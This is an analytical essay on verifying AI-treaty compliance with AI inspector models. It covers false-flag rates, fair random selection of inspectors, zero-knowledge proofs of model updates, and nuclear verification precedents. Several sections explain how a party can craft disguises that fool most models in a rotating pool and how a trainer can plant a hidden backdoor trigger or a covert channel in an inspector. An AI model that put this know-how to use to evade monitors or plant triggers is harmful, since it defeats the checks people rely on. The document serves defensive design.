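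In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might be mistakes, and said it would stop using automated scans for less serious violations unless a user reported them. A few months later, it reported that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by about half and that bullying and violent content had become slightly more common on Facebook.

In 2024, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined comments deleted from large Facebook and YouTube pages in France, Germany and Sweden. It judged 87.5% to 99.7% of them lawful, depending on the sample. These figures aren't false-flag rates, because a lawful comment can break a platform's rules, and page owners delete comments too.

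Nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write, but some users say they disguise lawful ones. Ella Steen and colleagues interviewed 19 TikTok creators for a 2023 study of "algospeak", coded language such as "unalive" for "kill". Creators used it because they expected the software to remove or hide legitimate posts on sensitive subjects. Once honest people use the same disguises as rule-breakers, a disguise is no longer good evidence of rule-breaking. An arms-control inspector could face the same problem if honest developers learned to tidy their logs to avoid false flags.

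### Reducing the harm

Publishing the rule removes the part of the margin that comes from not knowing where the flag is. In the earlier example, that cuts the margin for a 5% risk from 0.21 to 0.08. Good experimental evidence shows that clear rules can encourage honest people to take part. J. Nathan Matias (2019) randomly posted the rules at the top of some of 2,190 discussions in a large science forum on Reddit. This raised newcomers' compliance by more than 8 percentage points and their participation by about 70%. But these were short rules that anyone could follow. A student would learn very little about how to write from a neural network's published weights, while a state could use them to search for disguises.

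Publishing what happens after a flag is safer than publishing how the software works. This information could have reassured the European students who wrongly thought that software decided their cases, and it could reassure a state that feared automatic penalties. It would show a violator how much investigation to expect but give little help in avoiding detection.

Advance checks can remove the margin if the official inspector is certain to give the same record the same verdict. A party checks its plan and goes ahead if it passes. But if the inspector is wrong, the check encourages people to alter honest work until it passes, as the student with the 38% score did. Checking with a different model may not help either, given how much the detectors Park and colleagues tested disagreed. Each check also lets a violator test an evasion without penalty, so the number of checks has to be limited, though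 a tighter limit leaves honest parties with more to guess.

A third option is to penalize only repeated flags. If false flags are independent, a party that wants at most a 1% chance of two in a row can accept a 10% chance of each, so the margin it needs shrinks from 2.33s to 1.28s. A student who writes ten essays with a 5% risk on each has a 40% chance of at least one false flag but only about a 9% chance of two or more.

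The errors are often not independent. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* finds that they follow patterns in vocabulary and subject. If a detector mistakes a student's normal style for AI writing, it may flag many of their essays, and the repeated flags will look like stronger evidence of cheating. The rule then fails to protect students whom the detector consistently misjudges, though it still helps those flagged occasionally by chance.

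It also lets a violator offend once without consequence. That may be acceptable for essays, but not for a treaty that forbids even one large training run. Such a treaty would do better to require a different kind of evidence to confirm the first flag. For essays, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* recommends looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation. For a data center, the equivalent might be power readings or an interview with the engineers. An honest party flagged for its style could then clear itself, although a violator could escape by defeating either check.

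## Protocols for drawing and rotating inspector models at random

If A and B agree on a pool of inspector models and draw one at random for each inspection, B can examine every model without knowing which one will judge its records. Neither side will accept this if the other can steer the draw, so both must be able to check that it was random.

Cryptography has a well-known example of a random choice that nobody could check. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now secure much of the internet. NIST derived them from seeds by a public recipe but did not explain where the seeds came from. This left room for suspicion, because anyone who can try many seeds in private can keep the one that gives a convenient result. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that in October researchers at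 Anthropic traced the seeds to an ordinary random-number generator started with the clock time in 1997 and 1998. But the method yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody has explained the gap.

### Commit-and-reveal

The simplest fair draw needs only a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file or find a second file that matches it. Suppose the pool has ten models, numbered 0 to 9:

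1. A and B each pick a long random number.
2. Each sends the other the fingerprint of its number, which commits it to that number.
3. Once both fingerprints have arrived, each side reveals its number, and the other checks it against the fingerprint.
4. They add the two numbers and use the last digit. If A's number ends in 7 and B's in 5, model 2 does the inspection.

The draw is fair if at least one side picked its number at random. The numbers have to be long because if A picked a single digit, B could hash all ten digits and see which one matched A's fingerprint.

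The weakness is in step 3. If A reveals first, B learns the result before A does and can refuse to reveal its own number, perhaps blaming a computer failure. Suppose B has a disguise that passes eight of the ten models. A fair draw selects one of the other two 20% of the time. If a refusal leads to one new draw, A catches B only when both draws select one of those two, which happens 4% of the time. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) tries to limit this "last revealer attack" in larger groups by randomizing the order in which participants reveal.

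Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties cannot completely remove this kind of advantage by exchanging messages alone. But a treaty can attach consequences to a refusal. If B must reveal its number first, it has to decide whether to do so before it knows the result, and the treaty can treat a refusal as a violation. If A then refuses to reveal its own number, B passes the inspection, so A gains nothing by refusing.

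### Verifiable random functions

When the date of an inspection is drawn at random, the inspecting party (A) needs to know the result before the inspected party (B) does. A verifiable random function allows this. To use it, A keeps a secret key and gives B the matching public key. For each date, the function produces one number that only A can compute and a proof that B can check. If A inspects whenever the number falls in the lowest fifth of the range, it can arrive unannounced and then prove that it didn't choose the day.

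A must register its key before B contributes a random number to the calculation. Otherwise, A could try different keys until one produced the calendar it wanted. A must also protect the key, since a spy who copied it could work out every future inspection date. At the end of the year, A can publish the proofs for all the other days, which would show whether it had skipped any inspections to save effort.

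### Beacons and delay functions

A randomness beacon publishes a new random number at regular intervals. The best-known beacon with no single operator is drand, run by the League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organizations. Each member holds a share of a secret key and uses it to sign the number of the current round. Once enough members have signed, anyone can combine their partial signatures into a full one and hash it to get the random number. The full signature is the same whichever members contribute, so no member can steer the result.

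If 11 of 20 members must sign, any 11 could collude to compute every future number in advance, and any 10 could stop the beacon by refusing to sign. Two rival states would probably want their own version, run by organizations that neither could pressure.

A verifiable delay function is another way to deal with the last revealer. It takes a long time to compute, even on many machines at once, but its result is quick to check. Suppose A and B feed their numbers into a function that takes an hour to compute, and both must reveal within ten minutes. B can't know the outcome before it has to decide whether to reveal, unless it can compute the function more than six times as fast as the designers expected.

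In some versions, the other participants can recover a withheld number by doing a slow calculation. *RANDGENER* (2023) points out that the party withholding its number can still learn the outcome quickly while everyone else waits. It can't change the outcome, but an hour's warning of a visit could help a cheat.

### A beacon based on quantum physics

*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes a beacon that gets its randomness from pairs of entangled photons. Two measuring stations at NIST, about 110 meters apart, each select a measurement too quickly for a signal to reach the other station in time. The results are more strongly correlated than prearranged results could be, so even the maker of the equipment could not have known them beforehand.

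The University of Colorado commits to its analysis before NIST takes the data, and NIST publishes a fingerprint of the data. The university then commits to using the next drand number as the seed for turning the raw results into 512 random bits. Because the data are already fixed, nobody can choose them to suit the seed. The beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts during its first 40 days.

This is the strongest guarantee of unpredictability here, but users still have to trust that the recording devices work correctly and are secure. If A is the United States, B is unlikely to trust a US agency's assurance of that. The states could each run such a beacon and combine the outputs, but that would bring back the last-revealer problem.

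### What still holds in December 2026

Some of this cryptography now looks weaker. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on December 5 that their researchers had found flaws in current cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the flaw affects elliptic curves, which drand and most verifiable random functions use.

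*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) describes speculation that a new attack reduces the strength of a 256-bit curve from 128 bits to about 85. Cook estimates that the energy to break one key would then cost around $100 million, which would be a low price for a state that wanted to know every future inspection date. If the rumor is right, a 384-bit curve would restore the original strength.

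Drand's position is worse because its main networks use the BLS12-381 curve. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin said nation-state attackers may be able to break this curve, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026). Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports a related warning about a system that privacy apps use and that today's computers can attack. Anyone who recovered drand's secret key could predict its numbers without leaving a trace.

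Many delay functions rely on the same kind of arithmetic as the older RSA system, whose security is less clear. Martin (2026) says in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that social media claims that AI had broken RSA are false. But two days later, in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quoted the head of the internet company Cloudflare telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

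| Method | Main trust assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit-and-reveal | One side picks at random, and refusing to reveal has a penalty | No reported weakness in hash functions |
| Verifiable random function | A registers its key early and keeps it secret | Elliptic-curve versions in doubt |
| drand | Too few members collude to reach the threshold | Its curve may be within a state's reach |
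| Delay function | Nobody can compute it much faster than expected | Unclear for RSA-based versions |
| Quantum beacon | The recording equipment is honest and secure | Physics unaffected, but its seed comes from drand |

Two states can draw inspector models at random using a hash function instead of elliptic curves. State A starts with a secret number, hashes it repeatedly a thousand times, and gives state B the final value. For each draw, A reveals the value one step further back in the chain, and B checks that hashing it once gives the value it received before. A can't change the values after handing over the final one, and B can't predict them. If B supplies a random number after receiving the final value, and each draw combines that number with the newly revealed value, A also can't choose a chain in advance to get the draws it wants. This could replace a verifiable random function for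 a thousand draws.

In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) considers the ability to switch algorithms a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. A treaty should likewise let the parties replace the method for drawing inspector models without renegotiating the rest of the treaty.

### Sealing the records before the draw

If B finalizes its records after learning which model will inspect them, it can choose a disguise that fools that model. B could then pass every inspection with ten disguises, each of which fools one model. B therefore has to commit to its records before the draw by sending A a fingerprint of the complete set. After the draw, the sealed machine checks the records against that fingerprint before running the chosen model. The fingerprints of all ten models should also be on file, so that nobody can substitute a different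 model.

Each filing should get only one draw. If B could withdraw a flagged record and file it again, it would repeat this until it drew a model that didn't flag the record. The seal doesn't show that the records are true.

The same order works for sampling. An AI inspector can read every record, but A may be able to follow up only a few with interviews or physical checks. Suppose 50 of B's 5,000 records contain traces of a forbidden run. A random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 36% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 4%. If B knew the sample in advance, it would need to clean up only the sampled records.

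Drawing visit dates differs from drawing models because B shouldn't learn the date until the inspectors arrive. A public beacon reveals the result to both sides at once. That works for picking a model after B has sealed its records, but it could warn B of a visit hours in advance. A private draw that A can prove later is better for choosing dates.

### One disguise against ten models

Suppose again that B's disguise passes eight of the ten models. One draw catches it 20% of the time, which is just enough to deter B given the earlier gain of 1 and penalty of 4. If B has to use the disguise in ten filings, each with an independent draw, it escapes every time with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But a two-month run that appears in only two monthly filings would escape 64% of the time, so filings need to be frequent.

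| Models the disguise passes | Escapes one draw | Escapes five draws | Escapes ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Rotation is useless against a blind spot shared by the whole pool. B finds such a blind spot sooner when the models make similar errors. Suppose each model misses 20% of crafted disguises. If their errors are independent, B needs about 13,000 private attempts on average to find a disguise that fools at least eight of the ten models, and about 10 million to find one that fools all ten. If 5% of disguises fool every model, B needs about 20 attempts on average. Before relying on rotation, A should have its own team search for disguises that fool the whole pool.

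A could also run all ten models every time and count a flag from any of them. This would always catch the disguise that passes eight of them, but it would multiply the false flags. Drawing one model avoids the extra false flags but misses more violations.

A random draw also makes the verdict on an honest party depend partly on luck. If the chosen model flags a lawful record, B can run the other nine and show that they pass it. That is a reasonable defense, but a violator whose disguised record passes eight of the ten models could make nearly the same one.

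### Tests against attackers who know the pool

A moving-target defense keeps changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. In 2017, Sailik Sengupta and colleagues applied this idea to image classifiers by drawing one of several neural networks at random for each picture. They reported fewer errors on altered pictures.

This approach has held up poorly against stronger attacks. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses, two of which relied on random changes to the picture or the network. They designed each altered picture to fool the network on average across many random draws, and reduced both defenses' accuracy to zero.

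Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag tested random draws from a known set of networks in 2022. They showed that the usual attack can make such a defense look safer than it is, because it may settle on an image that pushes every network slightly toward a mistake but fools none of them. They designed an attack that goes through the networks one at a time, altering the image to fool each one while still fooling those already fooled. Against this attack, the random ensembles did worse than a single network trained to resist attack.

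These results raise a serious concern about a public pool, because B can run the same kind of search on its own cluster. Random draws can still help in some settings, as Geary and Gouk's mixtures of small decision trees did when gaming was moderately difficult.

Other recent work provides little direct evidence. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) proposes a pool of neural networks that the operator periodically replaces, but it combines the networks' outputs instead of drawing one network at random. *SAGE* (2025) chooses a defense for each sample based on the data, not at random, and reports no known earlier work on changing defenses for machine-learning intrusion detectors under adversarial attack.

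*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) changes the settings of a simulated power grid rather than rotating models. Detection fell as the attacker collected more past measurements, and it fell fastest under a method that chose changes by weighing costs and benefits. An inspector that rotates among the same few models could become predictable in a similar way if it uses some more often than others.

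### Precedents from nuclear arms control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already has a procedure in which the inspected party commits to its records before inspectors arrive. At some plants that make nuclear fuel, the operator regularly enters its receipts and shipments in an electronic "mailbox" and cannot change the entries later. Inspectors then arrive at random and at short notice to compare the material with the entries.

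New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, used a similar order. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after arriving in the country. The host then stated how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The two sides did not need a joint draw, because the host only needed every missile to match its declaration.

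Researchers have suggested choosing reference objects in the same way. To learn what detector reading a genuine warhead produces, inspectors need a warhead they trust is genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests taking one from an active missile during an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen launch site. A could similarly calibrate an AI inspector on lawful records drawn at random from B's ordinary work, so that B couldn't supply specially prepared ones.

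With these methods, inspectors can choose only from things they know about. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but an earlier system that focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. For AI, even a list of declared equipment is unlikely soon. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rates the feasibility of mandatory hardware inventories as low because no international body can demand them.

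Random choice can also help the host trust the inspector's equipment. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the inspectors supply n copies of a device. The host takes apart n − 2 of them, and the inspection uses the last two interchangeably. The chance that two doctored copies both survive is 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. A single doctored copy among ten would survive 20% of the time, so it is also important to compare the readings from the last two. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), the host builds the detectors instead, and the inspector chooses some for the inspection and can take the rest home to test.

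Kowitt and colleagues built their device from about 500 large analog parts because nobody can fully inspect a modern chip. An AI inspector needs many modern chips, so taking apart spare copies of its hardware would reveal less than taking apart spare copies of their device.

The inspector, conversely, worries that the host will tamper with the equipment. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* that New START required inspectors to send equipment 30 days ahead and let the host examine it for up to eight hours. They propose running secret random test inputs through the equipment before the host receives it and again after it comes back. In a demonstration with a radiation detector, differences between the two sets of outputs exposed two kinds of tampering. A could use the same method to test a machine that had been in B's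 data center.

### A public pool or a secret one

With a public pool, A withholds only the result of the draw, and only until B has sealed its records. B can then check the draw and run the same model itself. With a secret pool, A withholds the models, so B has to take them on trust. The advantage for A is that B can't measure what share of the models a disguise would fool.

The device-selection scheme suggests a compromise in which A commits to ten models, a joint draw picks eight for B to examine in full, and A uses the other two without showing them to B.

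| | Public pool, random draw | Secret pool | Eight of ten models opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| What B can examine | Every model | None | Eight models |
| What A withholds | The draw, until B seals its records | All the models | The two models it uses |
| What B can rehearse against | The whole pool | Old versions or its own guesses | Eight related models |
| What B has to trust | The drawing method | A | The draw, and that the last two resemble the rest |

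If A hid a spying function in one of the ten models, the function would have a 20% chance of ending up in use, assuming B would recognize it in any model B examined. With 50 models and 48 opened, the chance falls to 4%. However, B can rehearse better against the unseen models the more closely they resemble the examined ones, but if A makes them very different, B learns less about them from its examination.

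## Cryptographic proofs about undisclosed inspector updates

Suppose A finds a weakness in the inspector that reads B's records and wants to repair it without telling B what changed. B has little reason to accept an updated model whose weights it can't examine. A zero-knowledge proof could help, because it convinces B that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, A could prove, without showing B the weights, that the new model flags none of 3,000 lawful test records.

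### From secret weights to a checked statement

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, set out the procedure for companies that keep their models private. For an inspector, it would have five steps:

1. *Commit.* A gives B a fingerprint of the new weights. A can't change them afterwards, but it can prove things about them.
2. *Translate.* A writes the model as arithmetic constraints on whole numbers. A matrix multiplication becomes many multiply-and-add constraints. For functions such as exponentials, A proves that every input and output it used appears in an agreed table.
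3. *Prove.* A runs the model on the test records and computes a proof that all the constraints hold.
4. *Verify.* B checks the proof, which takes much less time than producing it.
5. *Bind.* The sealed machine in B's data center must run the weights behind the fingerprint and no others.

Translation is difficult because proof systems do arithmetic modulo a prime number, so values wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 17, for instance, 20 and 3 are the same number, so a careless translation would let A pass off a score of 20 as a 3. Ordinary models also use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of additions. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) replaces the model with an exact integer version and limits the size of every intermediate value so that nothing wraps around.

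Proofs can be much shorter than the computation because of methods such as sumcheck, which verifies a huge sum through a few random checks. Suppose A claims that g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y adds up to 9 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1:

- A adds up the cases for y and sends the formula 7x + 1. B checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9. B then picks a random number, say 5.
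- The formula gives 36 at x = 5, so A now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36. A sends 16y + 10. B checks that 10 + 26 = 36 and picks another random number, say 4.
- The second formula gives 74 at y = 4, so B only has to confirm that g(5, 4) = 74. In a real proof, A supplies this value by opening its commitment at that point.

If A had falsely claimed a total of 10, its first formula would have had to be wrong as well. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so checking the formula at a number drawn at random from billions would almost certainly expose the error. Each round halves the number of terms, so a billion terms need only 30 rounds. To make the proof zero-knowledge, A also masks its messages with random values.

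For the last step, South and colleagues include the fingerprint in every proof. A user who doubts an answer can then ask the provider to prove that it came from the same weights. This is awkward for a treaty because proving a real verdict requires both A's secret weights and B's secret records, and neither side holds both. The sealed machine would have to produce the proof, or at least compare the weights it loads with the fingerprint, and both sides would have to trust the machine. Harack suggests doing such checks in a neutral data center that both sides oversee.

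### Five statements and their gaps

| Statement about the new model | What a proof rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It is accurate enough on an agreed test set | A model that is broken or much worse than the old one | Training on the test; records unlike those in the test |
| It flags at most a set share of lawful test records | Widespread false accusations | False flags set off by a rare feature |
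| It agrees with the old model on reference cases | Quiet changes to verdicts B relies on | Every case that isn't on the list |
| A trained it by an approved procedure | Weights edited by hand and unapproved steps | Doctored training data and flaws in the procedure |
| It can output only "violation" or "no violation" | Copying B's files into a longer answer | Messages hidden in the timing or choice of verdicts |

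B's interest in the first statement depends on whether the new model will also inspect A. If it will, A could plant a phrase that makes the model pass A's violations. A treaty could avoid this by letting each side update only the inspector that reads the other side's records. A would then gain nothing from planting such a phrase, and B could concentrate on whether the model might falsely report violations or spy.

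The cap on false flags also limits spying. A's model could send information by flagging certain lawful records, but cutting the false flags in a year's filings from 50 to five reduces the information they can carry from about 400 bits to about 55. B can also count the flags it receives, without relying on the proof.

Reference cases work a little like legal precedents. B may have organized its data centers around practices that the old model passed, and the proof assures B that the updated model still passes them. A can leave the disguise it has just discovered out of the reference cases, so the proof doesn't have to reveal what the update fixed.

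A proof that A followed the approved training procedure does not show that the training data was acceptable. A could follow every approved step on examples that teach the model to flag one of B's programs. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) also discusses proofs about where training data came from, which would narrow this gap if B could agree on acceptable sources.

### What the proofs cost

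In 2024, the largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters. Proving one token of its output, roughly a word or part of one, took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key. That year, zkLLM proved a pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. *zkGPT*, a later system by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved an inference by the small model GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

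Proofs of training were further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, including ZKAudit and Kaizen, which took minutes to prove one training step of a small image model.

The results from autumn 2026 are much better. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a zero-knowledge proof system, and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg's Sable, released the same month, handles longer inputs.

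| System | What it proves | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | One token from a 250,000-parameter model | Enough memory for a 219 GB key | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB |
| ZKAudit, 2024 | One training step, 3.5 million parameters | Not given in the comparison | 328 s | 9 kB |
| Kaizen, 2024 | One training step, 10.1 million parameters | Not given in the comparison | 882 s | 1.6 MB |
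| zkLLM, 2024 | 2,048 tokens, 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 803 s | Under 200 kB |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | Main operations for 512 tokens, 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 131 s | 17–20 MiB for models a tenth the size |
| Sable, 2026 | 4,096 tokens, 32 billion parameters | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB |
| Sable, 2026 | 16,384 tokens, 32 billion parameters | One RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 346 MiB |
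| FlashProve, 2026 | 1,024 tokens, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | One H100 | About 9 s, in batches of 24 | 19 MB |

These figures cover different tasks and security levels, so they are only a rough guide to which system is best. The zkLLMPoT times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also lists a developer's figure of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100.

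At these speeds, proving a whole test set is realistic. For 3,000 one-token answers, the 2024 model with 250,000 parameters would have taken 97 days. FlashProve could prove 3,000 short records in under eight hours on one chip. Sable would need two weeks and about $840 to prove 3,000 records of 16,384 tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. That overhead is high for a public chatbot but manageable for an inspector that changes a few times a year.

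Only FlashProve can currently hide an update, though. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal all the weights. If each of B's 5,000 yearly filings came with a proof, B would have the whole model in under four years.

Record length is now a bigger obstacle than model size. FlashProve's 1,024 tokens are about 750 words, and Sable's 16,384 are about 12,000. Sable ran out of memory at twice that length, partly because attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, takes four times as much computation when the text doubles in length. The job registry of a large data center would be much longer. An inspector could read it in pieces, but a forbidden run spread over many small jobs may be detectable only when the model processes them together.

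By default, FlashProve checks only one output token, which is enough for an answer-only inspector that responds immediately. If the inspector reasons at length first, A must also prove the reasoning. FlashProve can check every token of a longer reply, but by a looser standard.

The integer version of a model is also slightly different from the original. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on tests of knowledge and mathematics. This is tolerable if A tests and runs the integer version, because a false-flag rate measured on the original model would not apply to it.

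Proofs of training still require a lot of computation, but proving a small update may be feasible. Low-rank adaptation trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xia and colleagues report that proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving an update with 1,000 steps would take up to three days. At the same overhead, proving a full two-month training run on the same hardware would take more than 160 years. A and B could therefore examine the original model together, and later proofs would only need to cover how A adapted it.

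Some checks that need less computation are unsuitable for secret models. *TOPLOC* needs only 258 bytes per 32 tokens, but the verifier must have the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) verifies a small sample of the computation in about 12 milliseconds, but each check reveals some of the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) scales to models with 70 billion parameters by proving randomly chosen layers. If a model had 80 layers and the proof covered ten, a change confined to one layer would go undetected 87.5% of the time.

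### What 3,000 clean results establish

If a model wrongly flags a share q of lawful records, it will get through n independent random records without a false flag with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

For n = 3,000, this falls to 5% when q is about 0.1%. A clean result therefore gives 95% confidence that the average false-flag rate is below about 0.1%, or five false flags in 5,000 filings. If the model's true rate is 1%, it will typically flag about 30 of the 3,000, and the 95% upper limit will be about 1.4%. To prove a cap of 1%, A therefore needs a model whose true rate is clearly below 1%.

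This is useful protection against a careless or broadly biased inspector, but it offers almost none against one that misbehaves only on rare inputs that someone has chosen. Suppose A plants a trigger that makes the model report a violation whenever a record contains one particular 128-bit string. The chance that any of 3,000 random records contains it is about 1 in 10³⁵, and proving a million more clean results would hardly help.

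B might not find the trigger even if it had the weights. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a model's trainer can use digital signatures to plant a backdoor that no efficient search of the model's answers will find. For some simple kinds of model, they could hide it even from people who had the weights. Keeping the update secret therefore removes less protection against planted triggers than it seems to. But if B had the weights, it could run each record before filing it to see whether the inspector would flag it, whereas with a secret update it finds out only when it is accused.

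The same limit applies to the miss rate. Catching all of 3,000 randomly chosen staged violations would suggest an average miss rate below 0.1%, but B won't choose its disguises at random.

The bound also assumes that A hasn't trained its model on the test cases. Liang and colleagues ensure this by requiring the trainer to commit to the weights before the auditor picks the test. A and B could do the same by using commit-and-reveal to draw the cases from a large pool.

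Even then, A must not be able to retry in private. A model with a true false-flag rate of 0.2% has only a 0.25% chance of a clean result on 3,000 cases, but A could expect one after about 400 fresh draws. This could happen if the fingerprint of the weights determined the test cases, because A could keep changing an unimportant weight until it got an easy test. B should contribute randomness to each draw, and the treaty should require a record of every failed attempt.

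Choosing a source for the lawful test records is harder. A has to run its model on them to produce the proof, but B won't hand over its real files. If the two sides use staged records, the 0.1% bound applies only to those, and they may look quite different from B's real files. They could run the test on B's files inside the sealed machine, but B would then have to trust the machine as well as the mathematics. South and colleagues point out that, in general, a proof of an evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation itself.

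### Proofs of false statements

A proof system is sound if a dishonest prover has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. In the sumcheck example, soundness depended on A not knowing B's random numbers in advance. Most practical systems avoid the back-and-forth with the Fiat–Shamir transformation, in which A computes each "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far. B can then check the proof later without having taken part.

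In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this can fail for GKR, a widely used method that chains sumchecks through the layers of a computation. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that, for any hash function, there is a computation for which the verifier will accept a false statement. Roughly, the computation contains the hash function itself, so it can calculate the supposedly unpredictable numbers and adjust to them. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) found the same kind of limitations for another common way of writing constraints.

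*New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, describes the 2025 result as exciting in theory but unlikely to lead to practical attacks, because the computations involved are still highly contrived. That is reassuring for commercial users, but a treaty needs more caution because a state with a strong motive to cheat might be willing to construct such a computation.

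There are three main fixes:

- *Fix the computation first.* B examines the list of constraints, and the two sides choose the hash function only afterwards. A then controls the weights but not the computation. This makes an attack much harder, although suitable weights can make a large network compute many things, possibly including a hash.
- *Use a more complex hash.* If the computation is too shallow to evaluate the hash function, it can't predict the numbers. This is difficult to guarantee for deep models.
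- *Let B send the numbers.* This removes the Fiat–Shamir step altogether.

The third is the safest, and two states could probably manage it. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens uses about 506,000 random challenges. If each challenge needed its own exchange, communication delays would add about eight minutes between machines in the same building, at a millisecond per exchange, and 28 hours between distant capitals, at 0.2 seconds per exchange. B's verifying computer should therefore sit next to A's. Outsiders would have to trust B about the result, because they couldn't tell whether A had known the challenges beforehand.

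Software bugs are a more ordinary danger. FlashProve's developers used the proof checker Lean to prove its protocol sound, but only tested the programs that implement it. Auditors of another proof system found that its verifier calculated one challenge incorrectly, which would have let a dishonest prover forge proofs. B should write its own verifier instead of using A's.

The recent doubts about elliptic curves also apply to zkLLMPoT, whose commitments rely on BLS12-381, the same curve that drand uses. If A could break the curve, A could commit to one set of weights and switch to another after seeing the test. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions instead, which is a good reason to prefer them for a treaty.

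### Publishing retired models

A could also keep each model secret while using it and publish it later. It would give B a fingerprint of the model at the start, run the model for, say, six months, and release the weights some time after retiring it. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, now publishes the models it is using.

Delayed disclosure allows the checks that a zero-knowledge proof can't provide. B can run all its past filings through the retired model and confirm that each verdict came from those weights. With an exact integer version of the model, the verdicts should match every time. If a lawful record was flagged, B can change the record a little at a time to find what caused the flag. A would have to expect that B might later discover any trigger it used. Rerunning the filings also takes far less computing power than proving every verdict, which takes Sable 41 to 50 times as long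 as the inference.

The drawback is that B has to wait. A false accusation may have led to penalties months earlier, and B can't take back a secret that a verdict revealed. The treaty could delay permanent penalties until B has examined the model, but the delay would also benefit a real violator.

Each release also gives B a model related to the current inspector to practice on. If A reads every record and follows up every flag, then with the earlier gain of 1 and penalty of 4, B is deterred as long as the current model catches at least 20% of the disguises that fool the retired one. A can estimate this rate before publishing by having its own team build disguises against the retired model and try them on the current one. The estimate may be too high, because B will keep only its best disguises.

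A longer delay before publication makes the old model less useful to B, but only if the versions differ in what they miss. If A replaces the inspector every six months and publishes each version a year after retiring it, the newest version B can study is always three versions behind the current one.

Zero-knowledge proofs and delayed disclosure work well together. A proof before deployment protects B from a broadly unfair model, and later publication discourages A from planting something the proof would miss, such as a hidden trigger. Neither helps if A saves the trigger for a crisis when it no longer cares what B will find out a year later.
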